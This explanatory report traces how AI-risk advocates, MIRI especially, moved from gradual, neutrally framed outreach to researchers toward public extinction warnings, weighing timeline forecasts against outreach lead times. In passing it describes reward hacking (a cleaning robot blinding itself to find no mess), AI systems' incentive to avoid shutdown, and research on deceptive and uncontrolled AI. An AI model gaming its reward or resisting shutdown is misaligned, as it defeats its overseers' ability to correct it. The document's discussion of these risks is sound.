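# Shorter AI timelines as a reason to replace gradual outreach with explicit extinction warnings

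## What was the gradual approach, and what was the alternative?

People who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity have long disagreed about how to tell others about the danger. For years, many of them focused on machine learning researchers, who build AI systems by training them on data. They worked gradually through papers, talks, workshops and private conversations that dealt with technical problems and mostly left out human extinction. From 2022 on, some organizations and campaigners began telling politicians and the public outright that AI might kill everyone, and usually asked for its development to stop. One reason they gave was that they had come to think powerful AI would arrive before the gradual approach could succeed.

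### AGI, superintelligence and extinction risk

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Neither term has a precise threshold. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can't tell exactly when they enter the cloud, but they all agree later that they have come out above it. Ord thinks we are already at the cloud's edge. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems count as AGI, and his own standard is only slightly higher.

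Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. This could happen without malice if a system pursued a badly specified goal and was too capable for anyone to correct or switch off. People would die because they were in its way or because it used up what they need to live. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in drive to preserve themselves.

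### Why a timeline is a spread of years

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or something close to it, will arrive. People often quote a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast. A full timeline spreads the probability over many years and may leave some for "never". Forecasters often summarize it by giving the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arrival.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in this way about machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The year 2022 passed without such a machine, an outcome to which those answers had given a 90% chance. (The sample leaned toward people who already took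 the idea seriously: of 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors.)

Even forecasters known for short timelines spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that he gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, 50% by 2030, and 90% by some time after 2050. He considered 2028 the most likely single year, but saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding that such AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now.

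Such forecasts also change. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the chance of roughly that kind of AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65% (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Other experts expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median arrival year of 2050. Some of the gap comes from the survey's definition of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The survey also asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could take longer than building one.

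Timelines also differ in which event they predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the arrival of a capability, its first effects on the physical world, and the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. People trying to reduce the risk have to act before the point of no return. Most published forecasts are about capabilities, so a campaigner who cites one also has to guess how much earlier or later that point will come.

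### One conversation, told twice

At a conference, someone worried about human extinction from AI might sit down next to a PhD student who trains robots by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program earns a numerical reward for doing well.

In the gradual version, the visitor and the student talk about a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for an office free of mess may disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. It may also knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. The student has seen her own robots do things like this. The visitor mentions a few experiments that nobody has run, sends her a paper and tells her about a workshop. If she takes up the problem, she will publish on it, her supervisor will read the drafts, and someone else in the lab may follow. Extinction comes up a year later, if at all, when she already cares about the subject for her own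 reasons.

In the explicit version, the visitor tells her that several companies are trying to build machines smarter than any human, that nobody knows how to control such a machine, that it may well kill everyone, and that governments should stop the work. The visitor might still mention the vase as a small illustration. The visitor wants her to sign a public letter or refuse to work for one of those companies, not just write a thesis chapter. She might act that same week, or she might decide that the visitor is a crank.

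The robot comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known example of neutral framing, which means presenting safety as an ordinary technical problem. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed five problems open to experiment:

- avoiding damaging side effects;
- avoiding "reward hacking", where a system earns its reward by a trick;
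- supervising a system when checking its work is expensive;
- letting it explore without disasters;
- keeping it reliable in surroundings unlike those of its training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligent agents mainly to set them aside. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Someone with no interest in persuasion could hold this view, because it is about how to do good science.

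Others chose neutral wording to suit their audience. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) covered similar topics, and Hendrycks, one of its four authors, later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that many of its academic readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, invited AI researchers to interviews about the future of their field with an invitation that mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety.

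Slow outreach and neutral wording usually went together, but they didn't have to. Some safety researchers spent long hours making the case for extinction risk itself to colleagues, one at a time and in cautious terms.

### Why anyone chose the slow method

The first reason for the gradual approach was a shortage of researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in the Alignment Newsletter that the open problems needed thousands of researchers, far more than the small community already worried about extinction could supply. He wanted over a third of the machine learning field to work on safety. He proposed getting there by offering problems that would build the community progressively and let support grow from within.

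Scientists take a problem seriously when their colleagues publish on it, and for a long time talking about AGI marked the speaker as unserious. *Reframing the AI Risk*, a 2022 forum post, described researchers who privately accepted the danger but stayed quiet because they would lose status by speaking up. It proposed discussing AI as software with an integrity problem, since most people already agree that nobody should put an unaudited program in charge of critical infrastructure. Once that framing had gained respect, advocates could move on to systems that act on goals of their own.

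One commenter predicted that researchers would work out what the new vocabulary meant and conclude that people worried about AI were "getting sneaky and using euphemisms now". Another objected that the word "bug" is misleading because it implies that engineers know what they want from an AI and only need to program it more carefully.

Researchers' agreement was also supposed to influence people outside the field. A commenter on the same post complained that people treat anyone who works in machine learning as an expert on AGI, including those who build spam filters. The slow method relied on this deference, because persuading researchers would then be an indirect way to persuade politicians and journalists some years later.

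Asking for a halt would have conflicted with the gradual approach, because AI safety researchers and AI developers were so closely connected. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an August 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compared them to environmental activists and oil companies going to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the leading AI companies. Alexander also raised objections to slowing AI down, which AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes. The objections were that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so more reckless developers would reach advanced AI first.

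### From technical agendas to public warnings

The technical agendas date from the mid-2010s. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, turned to theoretical work under the name Agent Foundations (MIRI, 2024). *Concrete Problems* followed in 2016.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months AI was a subject of ordinary conversation. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

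The one-sentence extinction statement appeared on May 30. Its signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winners who helped create modern machine learning. Hinton and Bengio also gave public warnings of their own that year. The organizers wrote in the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as extreme.

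During 2023 MIRI began to prioritize policy and communications over research, a change it announced in January 2024. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond its pause letter and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

### Wording, audience and aim

The speakers changed what they said, whom they addressed, and what they wanted done. People often describe these three changes as one shift from quiet to loud.

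| | Wording | Audience | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents, side effects, reward hacking | Machine learning researchers | More research |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control, lost jobs, propaganda; the word "extinction" does not occur in the text | AI labs, then governments | A halt of at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Policymakers and the public | A "global priority", with no measure named |
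| MIRI from 2023 | Extinction | Policymakers and the public | An international halt |

The extinction statement used the word "extinction", which the pause letter had not, but it did not repeat the letter's demand for a halt. That partly explains how the heads of three leading AI companies could sign the statement and continue developing more powerful systems.

Each change can also happen alone. A professor who tells colleagues that their work might end in human extinction, and asks them to study the inner workings of neural networks, has changed only the wording. An engineer who briefs a parliamentary committee on testing standards has changed only the audience. Evidence about one change is therefore not necessarily evidence about another. A poll in which voters accept the word "extinction" does not show that they would accept a ban, and a researcher put off by the demand for a halt may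 not object to plain language.

### The timeline argument in its simplest form

The argument from timelines compares how long gradual outreach takes to produce a result that can reduce the risk with how long remains before AI becomes too powerful for that result to matter. If outreach takes longer, the result comes too late, however good the work is. Ord's list of projects that produce results only after a number of years comes close to describing gradual outreach. It includes founding a research field, building a movement, completing a PhD and training promising students.

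Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that someone who expects AGI within two years might think, "We can’t be standing around writing."

The time left is uncertain, so gradual outreach can only be given odds of finishing in time. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes ten years. If it had begun in 2016, it would have finished in 2026, with better than even odds of being in time on the medians that Müller and Bostrom collected. If it began in 2026, it would finish in 2036. On Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, its odds of being in time were worse than even, and his group's November update lowered them further. Ord's median for AI capable of taking over the world if its goals went wrong is 2038, which makes the odds slightly better than even. The Forecasting Research Institute panel gave AGI only a 25%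 chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it comes this century, which makes the odds better than 75%.

Even if a short timeline makes ten years of workshops a poor choice, a public warning may not be a good choice either, because it also takes time to work. People have to hear it, believe it and get a government to act.

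## What had gradual outreach achieved, and how long did it take?

The ten years in that example are a guess, because nobody has followed gradual outreach from a first conversation to a safer AI system. Several people have tracked parts of the process, though. They recorded how researchers reacted to different introductions to the subject, asked them months later whether anything had changed, and surveyed graduates of training programs. Their findings allow a rough estimate of the lead time, the time between starting an activity and getting a result that can reduce the risk.

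### How researchers reacted to talk of extinction

As a student in Tübingen, Germany, Marius Hobbhahn talked to between 100 and 200 academics about AI safety, most of them PhD students, in brief chats beside a poster, invited talks and group meetings. He reported in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) that people took him less seriously when he began with extinction. If they couldn't picture how AI would kill everyone, they assumed that he wanted attention or wasn't doing serious research. He found this understandable, because he is skeptical himself when someone says that nuclear power plants or fertilizer will end civilization and he can't think of how it would happen.

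He did better when he began with a technical problem, such as how little anyone knows about what goes on inside a neural network. He might ask people to think about how good GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already was, how much better a similar system could be in ten years, and what could go wrong if nobody understood it. That usually convinced them that someone should work on the problem.

The researchers Hobbhahn spoke to seldom changed what they did, even when they agreed that the problem was very big and knew how they could help. PhD students need publications to stay in academia, and they knew that safety work might not get them any. Many preferred to describe their existing topic so that it sounded like AI safety. Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convert people. Instead, he explained why some researchers worked on the problem and suggested safety topics close to what his listeners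 already studied, such as reward design for someone in reinforcement learning.

Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, although he had spoken to only a handful of professors. He suggested that their status depended on their current field, that they had seen plenty of hype come to nothing, and that a PhD student had little influence on them. Similarly, in AI Impacts' larger 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, those with five years' experience or less thought the risks were greater than their seniors did, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* (2022). Senior people supervise students, review papers and influence funding, so an approach that mainly wins over students has to wait for them to become senior before it gains that influence.

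Hobbhahn chose which opening to use with each person rather than running an experiment, and he gave no counts of how people responded to each one. One commenter, who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, agreed with almost all of his observations but had found conservative academics quite responsive to arguments about extinction.

The conversations had also become much easier than they were three years earlier. Hobbhahn said he might just have got better at them, but he also thought AI had become capable enough for people to imagine the danger. If he was right about AI, some of the growing sympathy would have come without any outreach. Sympathy has kept growing since then. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing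 or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### Eight introductions, rated by 28 researchers

In December 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns published a small pilot study of which introductions to AI safety machine learning researchers prefer. They randomly chose researchers who had papers at one or more of three leading conferences in 2021 (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). About 28 of them went through the same eight essays and talks in a set order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

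"More Is Different for AI" scored highest on the three ratings combined. It is a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt about how AI systems change in kind as they grow. A talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers came next, roughly level with an essay by Sam Bowman urging his colleagues in language research to engage with safety. Pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell followed, and then a talk by the safety researcher Paul Christiano. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment (getting AI to do what its designers intend) could be hard was second to last, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI was last.

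People already worried about AI tended to love the Cotra and Carlsmith pieces. The researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence. Some disliked philosophical arguments and a focus on existential risk or fear. This fits Hobbhahn's experience.

But researchers can like a text without acting on it. Gates and Burns didn't ask in these ratings whether a piece had changed anyone's view of extinction risk, or check what the researchers worked on afterwards. Readers can easily agree with a text when agreeing doesn't require them to do anything. One commenter pointed out that an essay on a different subject could have won.

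Steinhardt's posts barely mentioned alignment and made no explicit claim about extinction. Another commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on with the same career. On this view, researchers disliked the claim itself, so better wording would help only by hiding it. Gates's talk is a partial counterexample, because it discussed alignment and existential risk throughout and still ranked near the top. Reputation may also have mattered, since several of the better-liked pieces came from respected machine learning researchers. Nobody tested how Carlsmith's argument would have done under Steinhardt's name.

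Defenders of the gentler texts saw them as a first step. A researcher who starts thinking about where AI is going might be more open to arguments about extinction a few months or a year later. That is plausible, but it can delay the discussion of extinction by up to a year.

One commenter in the discussion used short timelines to argue for *more* of this kind of persuasion. They wrote that with so little time left, advocates should make the most convincing arguments, even if those were somewhat less truthful. Others replied that people recruited with bad arguments would be unlikely to do good alignment research, and the commenter called one of these replies "a nice rebuttal".

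### From a conversation to a change in someone's work

Gates had also interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. The invitation was neutral, but in the interviews Gates asked the researchers what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees five or six months later, and 82 replied. Of those followed up, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to take new actions in their work. The second question was yes-or-no, so reading a paper could have counted as much as changing fields. The interviewees were also unusually willing to take part, since fewer than 5% of the conference authors Gates wrote to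 usually responded, and Gates thought those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people with time to spare.

The nonprofit Arkose tried to reach more experienced people, holding one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average. This outreach was gradual but not neutrally framed. Staff introduced existential and catastrophic risks from AI, discussed research related to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs, funding or training.

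Arkose reported that 52% of the professionals who had a call gave feedback, and that 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 41% of everyone who had a call. They answered right after the call, when they could report little more than what they intended to do. Only 4% had a second or third call, although 114 people set goals for the staff to check on later. Arkose asked people again after six months but kept individual outcomes private.

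Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding. It had applied to all the major funders interested in field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people in AI safety. Most of them gave little or no explanation for turning it down. When someone asked why, the reply included a guess that funders worried about poor outreach putting senior people off. There is no sign that the funders thought time was too short for this kind of work, so the closure is not evidence about timelines.

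The calls reached few people for the effort involved. Staff invited 200 to 500 professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. If 15% of the 311 went on to do something new at work, as in Gates's interviews, eighteen months of calls would have influenced the work of about 47 people. A bigger budget would have helped by paying for more callers, but it wouldn't have done much to shorten the months or years each person then needed to become useful.

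### How fast the field grew

The number of people in AI safety grew faster than these conversations might suggest. Benjamin Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) estimated that there were about 400 at the start of 2023. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the number at about 1,100 full-time equivalents by 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work.

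The same analysis estimated that the technical safety workforce grew by 21% a year, enough to double in a little over three and a half years. The true rate may have been higher, because the model assumed that every organization had always been as large as it was in 2025, which inflated the early numbers and made later growth look slower. The headcounts were rough guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and one reader suspected that the current total was 50 to 100% too low. Another thought that the workforce making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If so, safety researchers were becoming a smaller share of the combined workforce even as their numbers rose.

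Other estimates are higher. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, estimates that the field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number of people working on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands.

Hendrycks wanted thousands of researchers. If the field grows 21% a year, the 600 technical researchers in 2025 would become 3,000 in 2033 or 2034. If Kidd's figure is right and mostly counts researchers, the field may already be close to that number.

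Hendrycks had also wanted over a third of the machine learning field to work on safety. Published papers give a rough measure of progress. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how little safety research deals with racism, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. If the share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would pass a third in about 2029, though growth that fast seldom lasts. The count left out general work on making AI systems reliable, which Hendrycks would have included, so by his standard the share was already higher.

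Most of these papers had little directly to do with extinction. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training accounted for 72% of them. Over the six years, Silva found only 28 papers on deceptive AI, keeping untrusted AI under control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. The count left out forums and blogs, where safety researchers also publish. Still, neutral framing seems to have attracted many more people to the problems it emphasized than to those that had originally worried its advocates.

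Nobody knows how much of this growth came from gradual outreach. The number of technical staff began to rise quickly around 2020, well before ChatGPT or the public warnings of 2023, which suggests that the earlier work had some effect. The sharp rise in papers began later, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. By then researchers had heard the warnings and had powerful language models to study.

### From first contact to a safer system

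The lead time for one researcher is the time it takes to decide to work on safety, retrain, produce a useful result, and get a developer to adopt it.

Gates's interviews are the best evidence on the decision. About one person in seven reported doing something new within six months, but there is no later follow-up to show how many changed fields.

There is more information about retraining. MATS (2026) ran its autumn 2026 fellowship for ten weeks, as part of a move to three fellowships a year. Of the 36 spring 2024 fellows who stayed on for an extension, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. These fellows were very different from the typical researcher at a poster session, though. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and some fellows already have safety experience when they arrive. Kidd says the program focuses on speeding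 up people who are already entering the field, because training a researcher from scratch takes a long time, many drop out, and mentors are scarce. Someone who starts with a PhD needs about five years.

The shortage of mentors has become more important as the number of juniors has grown. Fellowships across the field were expecting 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while organizations struggled to find senior researchers to supervise them. Recruiting more students doesn't solve that problem, but recruiting professionals like those Arkose called might.

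First results can come quickly. Three-quarters of the 2024 extension group published a paper, forum post or code, and conferences accepted 57% of that work. Papers at top conferences take longer. MATS (2026) analyzed an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, in which 18% of respondents from the newest cohorts had one, compared with 30% from the cohorts before them and 47% from older ones. The survey percentages pool small groups, successful alumni were probably more likely to answer, and none of these figures measure whether the work made AI safer.

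There is the least data on adoption by developers. It may be quick when the researchers already work with a developer. Fellows at Anthropic discovered that one model can pass on traits to another through seemingly unrelated data, and the company's staff could use that finding immediately. But adopting even an insider's idea can take years. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgments of its behavior in 2017, and OpenAI made it standard in its commercial language models only in early 2022.

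| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to work on safety | 6 months | 1 year | One follow-up after five or six months |
| Retraining | 6 months | 5 years | Graduate surveys for the fast case; the length of a PhD for the slow one |
| Producing a useful result | 6 months | 1 year | Publication rates, but nothing on usefulness |
| Adoption by a developer | 6 months | 5 years | Individual examples only |
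| Total | 2 years | 12 years | |

In the fast case, a skilled engineer gets a fellowship on the first attempt and then works closely with a developer. The slow case is closer to that of the robotics student at the conference, although she might save a year or so by publishing before finishing her PhD. Most people would never complete either route.

If outreach began in 2026, the engineer, the fast case, would finish in 2028, and the student, the slow case, in 2038. Under Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the engineer had roughly a 75% chance of finishing in time, and the student had a less than even chance. His group's November update lowered the engineer's chance to close to 50%. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger reason against recruiting students than against recruiting experienced people.

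This estimate covers only the direct route, in which a new researcher produces something a developer uses. Advocates of gradual outreach also hoped agreement would spread from researcher to researcher and eventually to politicians. Nobody has measured how long that takes, though Rob Bensinger of MIRI complained that ideas were spreading too slowly among researchers.

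## What did the organizations say about timelines when they changed course?

Bensinger made that complaint in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He thought that good introductions to the danger already existed for every kind of reader, but that researchers who became worried rarely told anyone. They feared for their reputations, colleagues might take such talk as an attack on their field, and scientists have few norms for holding back research because of its possible consequences decades later.

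Bensinger wanted everyone worried about AGI to say so bluntly. His example was 2014, when Stephen Hawking wrote a careful essay about the danger, but people started talking about it only after Elon Musk remarked, almost in passing, that AI developers were summoning a demon. Bensinger thought a sober tone signaled to listeners that the subject was risky to discuss.

He wanted the news to spread faster but gave no deadline. His closest thing to a forecast was a summary of another researcher's scenario, in which AI overwhelms the world over about thirty years. His argument works almost as well with thirty years left as with five. He also still wanted to reach mainly machine learning researchers, so he was proposing new wording for the same audience.

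Bensinger's argument doesn't depend much on his timeline, since his conclusion would mostly still follow if he expected AGI much later. At MIRI, where he worked, beliefs about timelines had already changed the strategy twice, but they hadn't led to public warnings either time.

### A shorter timeline made MIRI quieter

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, though they still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that it would take longer. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had gone from losing to professional Go players to beating the best of them within months, without any major new idea. Money and talent were flowing into AI, and leading groups now named AGI as their goal.

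MIRI reasoned that if AGI came soon, few important newcomers would enter the field before then, so the people already in it would have more influence over the outcome. It therefore spent less time on broad communication and more on exchanging ideas with OpenAI, DeepMind, other safety researchers and a large funder, Open Philanthropy. It also kept some of its new research private, partly because publishing might help someone build AGI sooner.

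A shorter timeline first led MIRI to talk to fewer people. An advocate with a short timeline has reason to warn the public only if they also believe something about the audiences, such as that insiders won't be persuaded in time or that outsiders will listen. MIRI came to hold both beliefs several years later.

The second change came in December 2020, when Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* that the research he had been most excited about since 2017 had "largely failed". The team had looked for a new foundation for advanced AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. Soares wasn't sure whether the team, the problem or the theory was at fault. He wrote that the whole field was working under a deadline, and he gave up on the research partly because it was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive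 and how hard alignment looked.

This is MIRI's clearest statement of the timeline argument, and it came almost two years before ChatGPT. But the new plans MIRI was considering in 2020 were all research plans. It might bring together several approaches to alignment, commit to an entirely new one, or carry over ideas from the old project. None of these plans involved talking to governments or the public. MIRI had given up one line of research because of the deadline, and for the next two years it mostly looked for a better one.

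### Thirty years of research and nine years to AGI

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME on March 29, 2023, that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from a first idea to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long. He added that researchers would have to get it right on the first serious attempt, because a failure would kill them. He gave no date for superhuman AI and thought a company might cross a critical threshold without noticing.

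The best figure for the time remaining before AGI comes from a poll MIRI took of most of its researchers that fall. Their median estimate was 9 years and their mean was 14.6, pulled up by one answer of 52 years. The majority expected AGI in under ten years.

If the safety research takes 30 years and AGI arrives in nine, the research would finish 21 years too late. Even if the staff were far too pessimistic and AGI takes 18 years, the research would finish 12 years too late. It would finish first only if AGI were more than 30 years away, which MIRI said no longer seemed likely. However, the 30-year figure was Yudkowsky's estimate, and the only basis he gave for it was the comparison with AI's history.

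MIRI's argument can therefore hold even if its timeline is far off, but it depends much more on how long alignment takes. Someone who accepted the nine years but thought researchers could solve alignment in eight would have good reason to keep doing research. One commenter on MIRI's January 2024 announcement thought a solution was possible within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter counted only ten or twenty people who had ever tried an original approach, and said that hard problems are sometimes solved suddenly, as when Einstein published special relativity after others had spent decades searching for the ether.

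In a reply in the same discussion, a writer on MIRI's side defended the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, adding that "absent that premise I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention". The writer thus acknowledged that the conclusion depends on how the time needed for alignment research compares with the time available. This doesn't settle which of the two matters more, but on the figures above it is the time needed for research.

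### Why MIRI went public in 2023

MIRI had believed in a deadline since at least 2020, so that belief alone can't explain why it turned to the public in 2023. In the January 2024 announcement, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attributed the change to three developments of the previous year.

The first was the quality of OpenAI's new models, GPT-3.5 (which powered the first ChatGPT) and GPT-4. "We already had short timelines", Bourgon wrote, but the models had made some of the staff more pessimistic. They now found it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms.

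The second was that politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and his interview on the podcast Bankless was also received better than expected. The third was a wider shift in the Overton window, including among machine learning researchers. Bourgon pointed to Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement. He had also attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

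Bourgon didn't rank the three reasons, but two are about audiences and only one is about the speed of AI. He gave both kinds of reason earlier in the announcement, when explaining why MIRI had come to put more hope in an international agreement than in research. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the moderate success of its communications had given it more hope of a political one. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, gave the same two reasons that April.

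MIRI was not confident that the new strategy would work, either. It thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. When all the options look that bad, a small change in the odds of one can be enough to change the plan. The good reception in 2023 may have improved the odds of policy work by that much, though it was far from showing that governments would agree to a halt.

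Explanations like Bourgon's call for some caution, because he gave his after MIRI had changed course. An organization whose main research program has failed needs something else to do, and can find respectable reasons for whatever it chooses. This doubt doesn't apply to the complaint about slow research, which Soares had made in 2020, when MIRI still planned to continue its research. The evidence for the hopes about the public is Yudkowsky's article. He wrote that people outside the industry, on first hearing of extinction risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get people in the industry to take the risk seriously.

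Timelines also matter to MIRI's new strategy because a halt would give researchers more time. MIRI had become more pessimistic about alignment research succeeding without one, though not everyone there agreed that research should come second in the meantime. In a December 2024 update, MIRI (2024) repeated that its own research and the field's had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", again without giving a date for the disaster.

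### The reasons for blunt language

Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, set out its communications strategy in May 2024. In it, MIRI (2024) warned that "the clock is ticking", because companies kept training more powerful systems and there was no sign of the laws it wanted. It drew the modest conclusion that governments and AI companies should prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development if they later decided to.

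The case for blunt language came separately. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, to stay well inside the Overton window and to save up credibility rather than spend it on seeming weird. She turned the advice down for three reasons:

- Many organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach. Some of their staff agreed with MIRI in private and said something weaker in public, so hardly anyone was speaking candidly.
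- Audiences were tired of politics as usual and could tell when someone was manipulating them.
- MIRI was asking for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, and politicians would act on so large a request only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death. Duleba thought this was probably the most important reason.

None of the three reasons depends on when AGI arrives. If the danger were forty years away, a worldwide shutdown would still be just as large a request, and voters would be just as tired of politics. A longer timeline might weaken the case for asking now, but it would barely change how MIRI should phrase the request.

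MIRI also planned for more than a few months. Duleba wanted a new website, a detailed online reference and a short book for general readers, and she wanted much of this material to stay useful for several years. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out sixteen months later, in September 2025. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's companion website, says that it might take another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow. The site still urges people to act soon because the date is unknown, an argument that is harder to disprove than a forecast.

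MIRI's main audience was now policymakers and their advisers, especially those with a background in national security, followed by the public. It didn't expect to convince a large majority of recognized AI experts, and didn't think it had to. But Duleba still wanted to reach deeply technical readers, who were MIRI's strongest advocates and the hardest to talk out of their views. She also wanted their criticism, because she thought only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high enough standard.

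### An argument from the calendar, and one from honesty

Greg Colbourn, who was campaigning for a worldwide moratorium, based his argument much more directly on how little time was left. In May 2023, less than two months after GPT-4 came out, he wrote that AGI had more or less arrived, that alignment research was years behind, and that people might have only months to bring AI under control.

Colbourn reasoned that GPT-4 was already about as good as people at language. Ten billion dollars, which several companies could afford, would buy around a hundred times the computing power OpenAI had used to train it. Programmers were connecting GPT-4 to planning software and other tools so it could act by itself. With these tools, he thought, the next model might produce its own successor within weeks, and the one after that might take days. A commenter replied that companies' ability to pay for the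 next generation of models didn't show that those models would produce their own successors in this way. The commenter added that phone calls and video footage, which Colbourn expected to supply more training data, might not make a model much better at writing code.

Colbourn based practical advice on his timeline, and some of it matches the comparison of lead times for the engineer and the student. He told newcomers to alignment research to consider campaigning for a pause instead, unless they were geniuses or had a major new insight, because without a pause they wouldn't have time to build a career and contribute anything useful. He asked established researchers to speak out in public, and campaigners to spend less time polishing their drafts and leave out the caveats. He wanted people to drop their other work until a moratorium was in place, and was selling a significant part of his own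 assets to help fund the effort.

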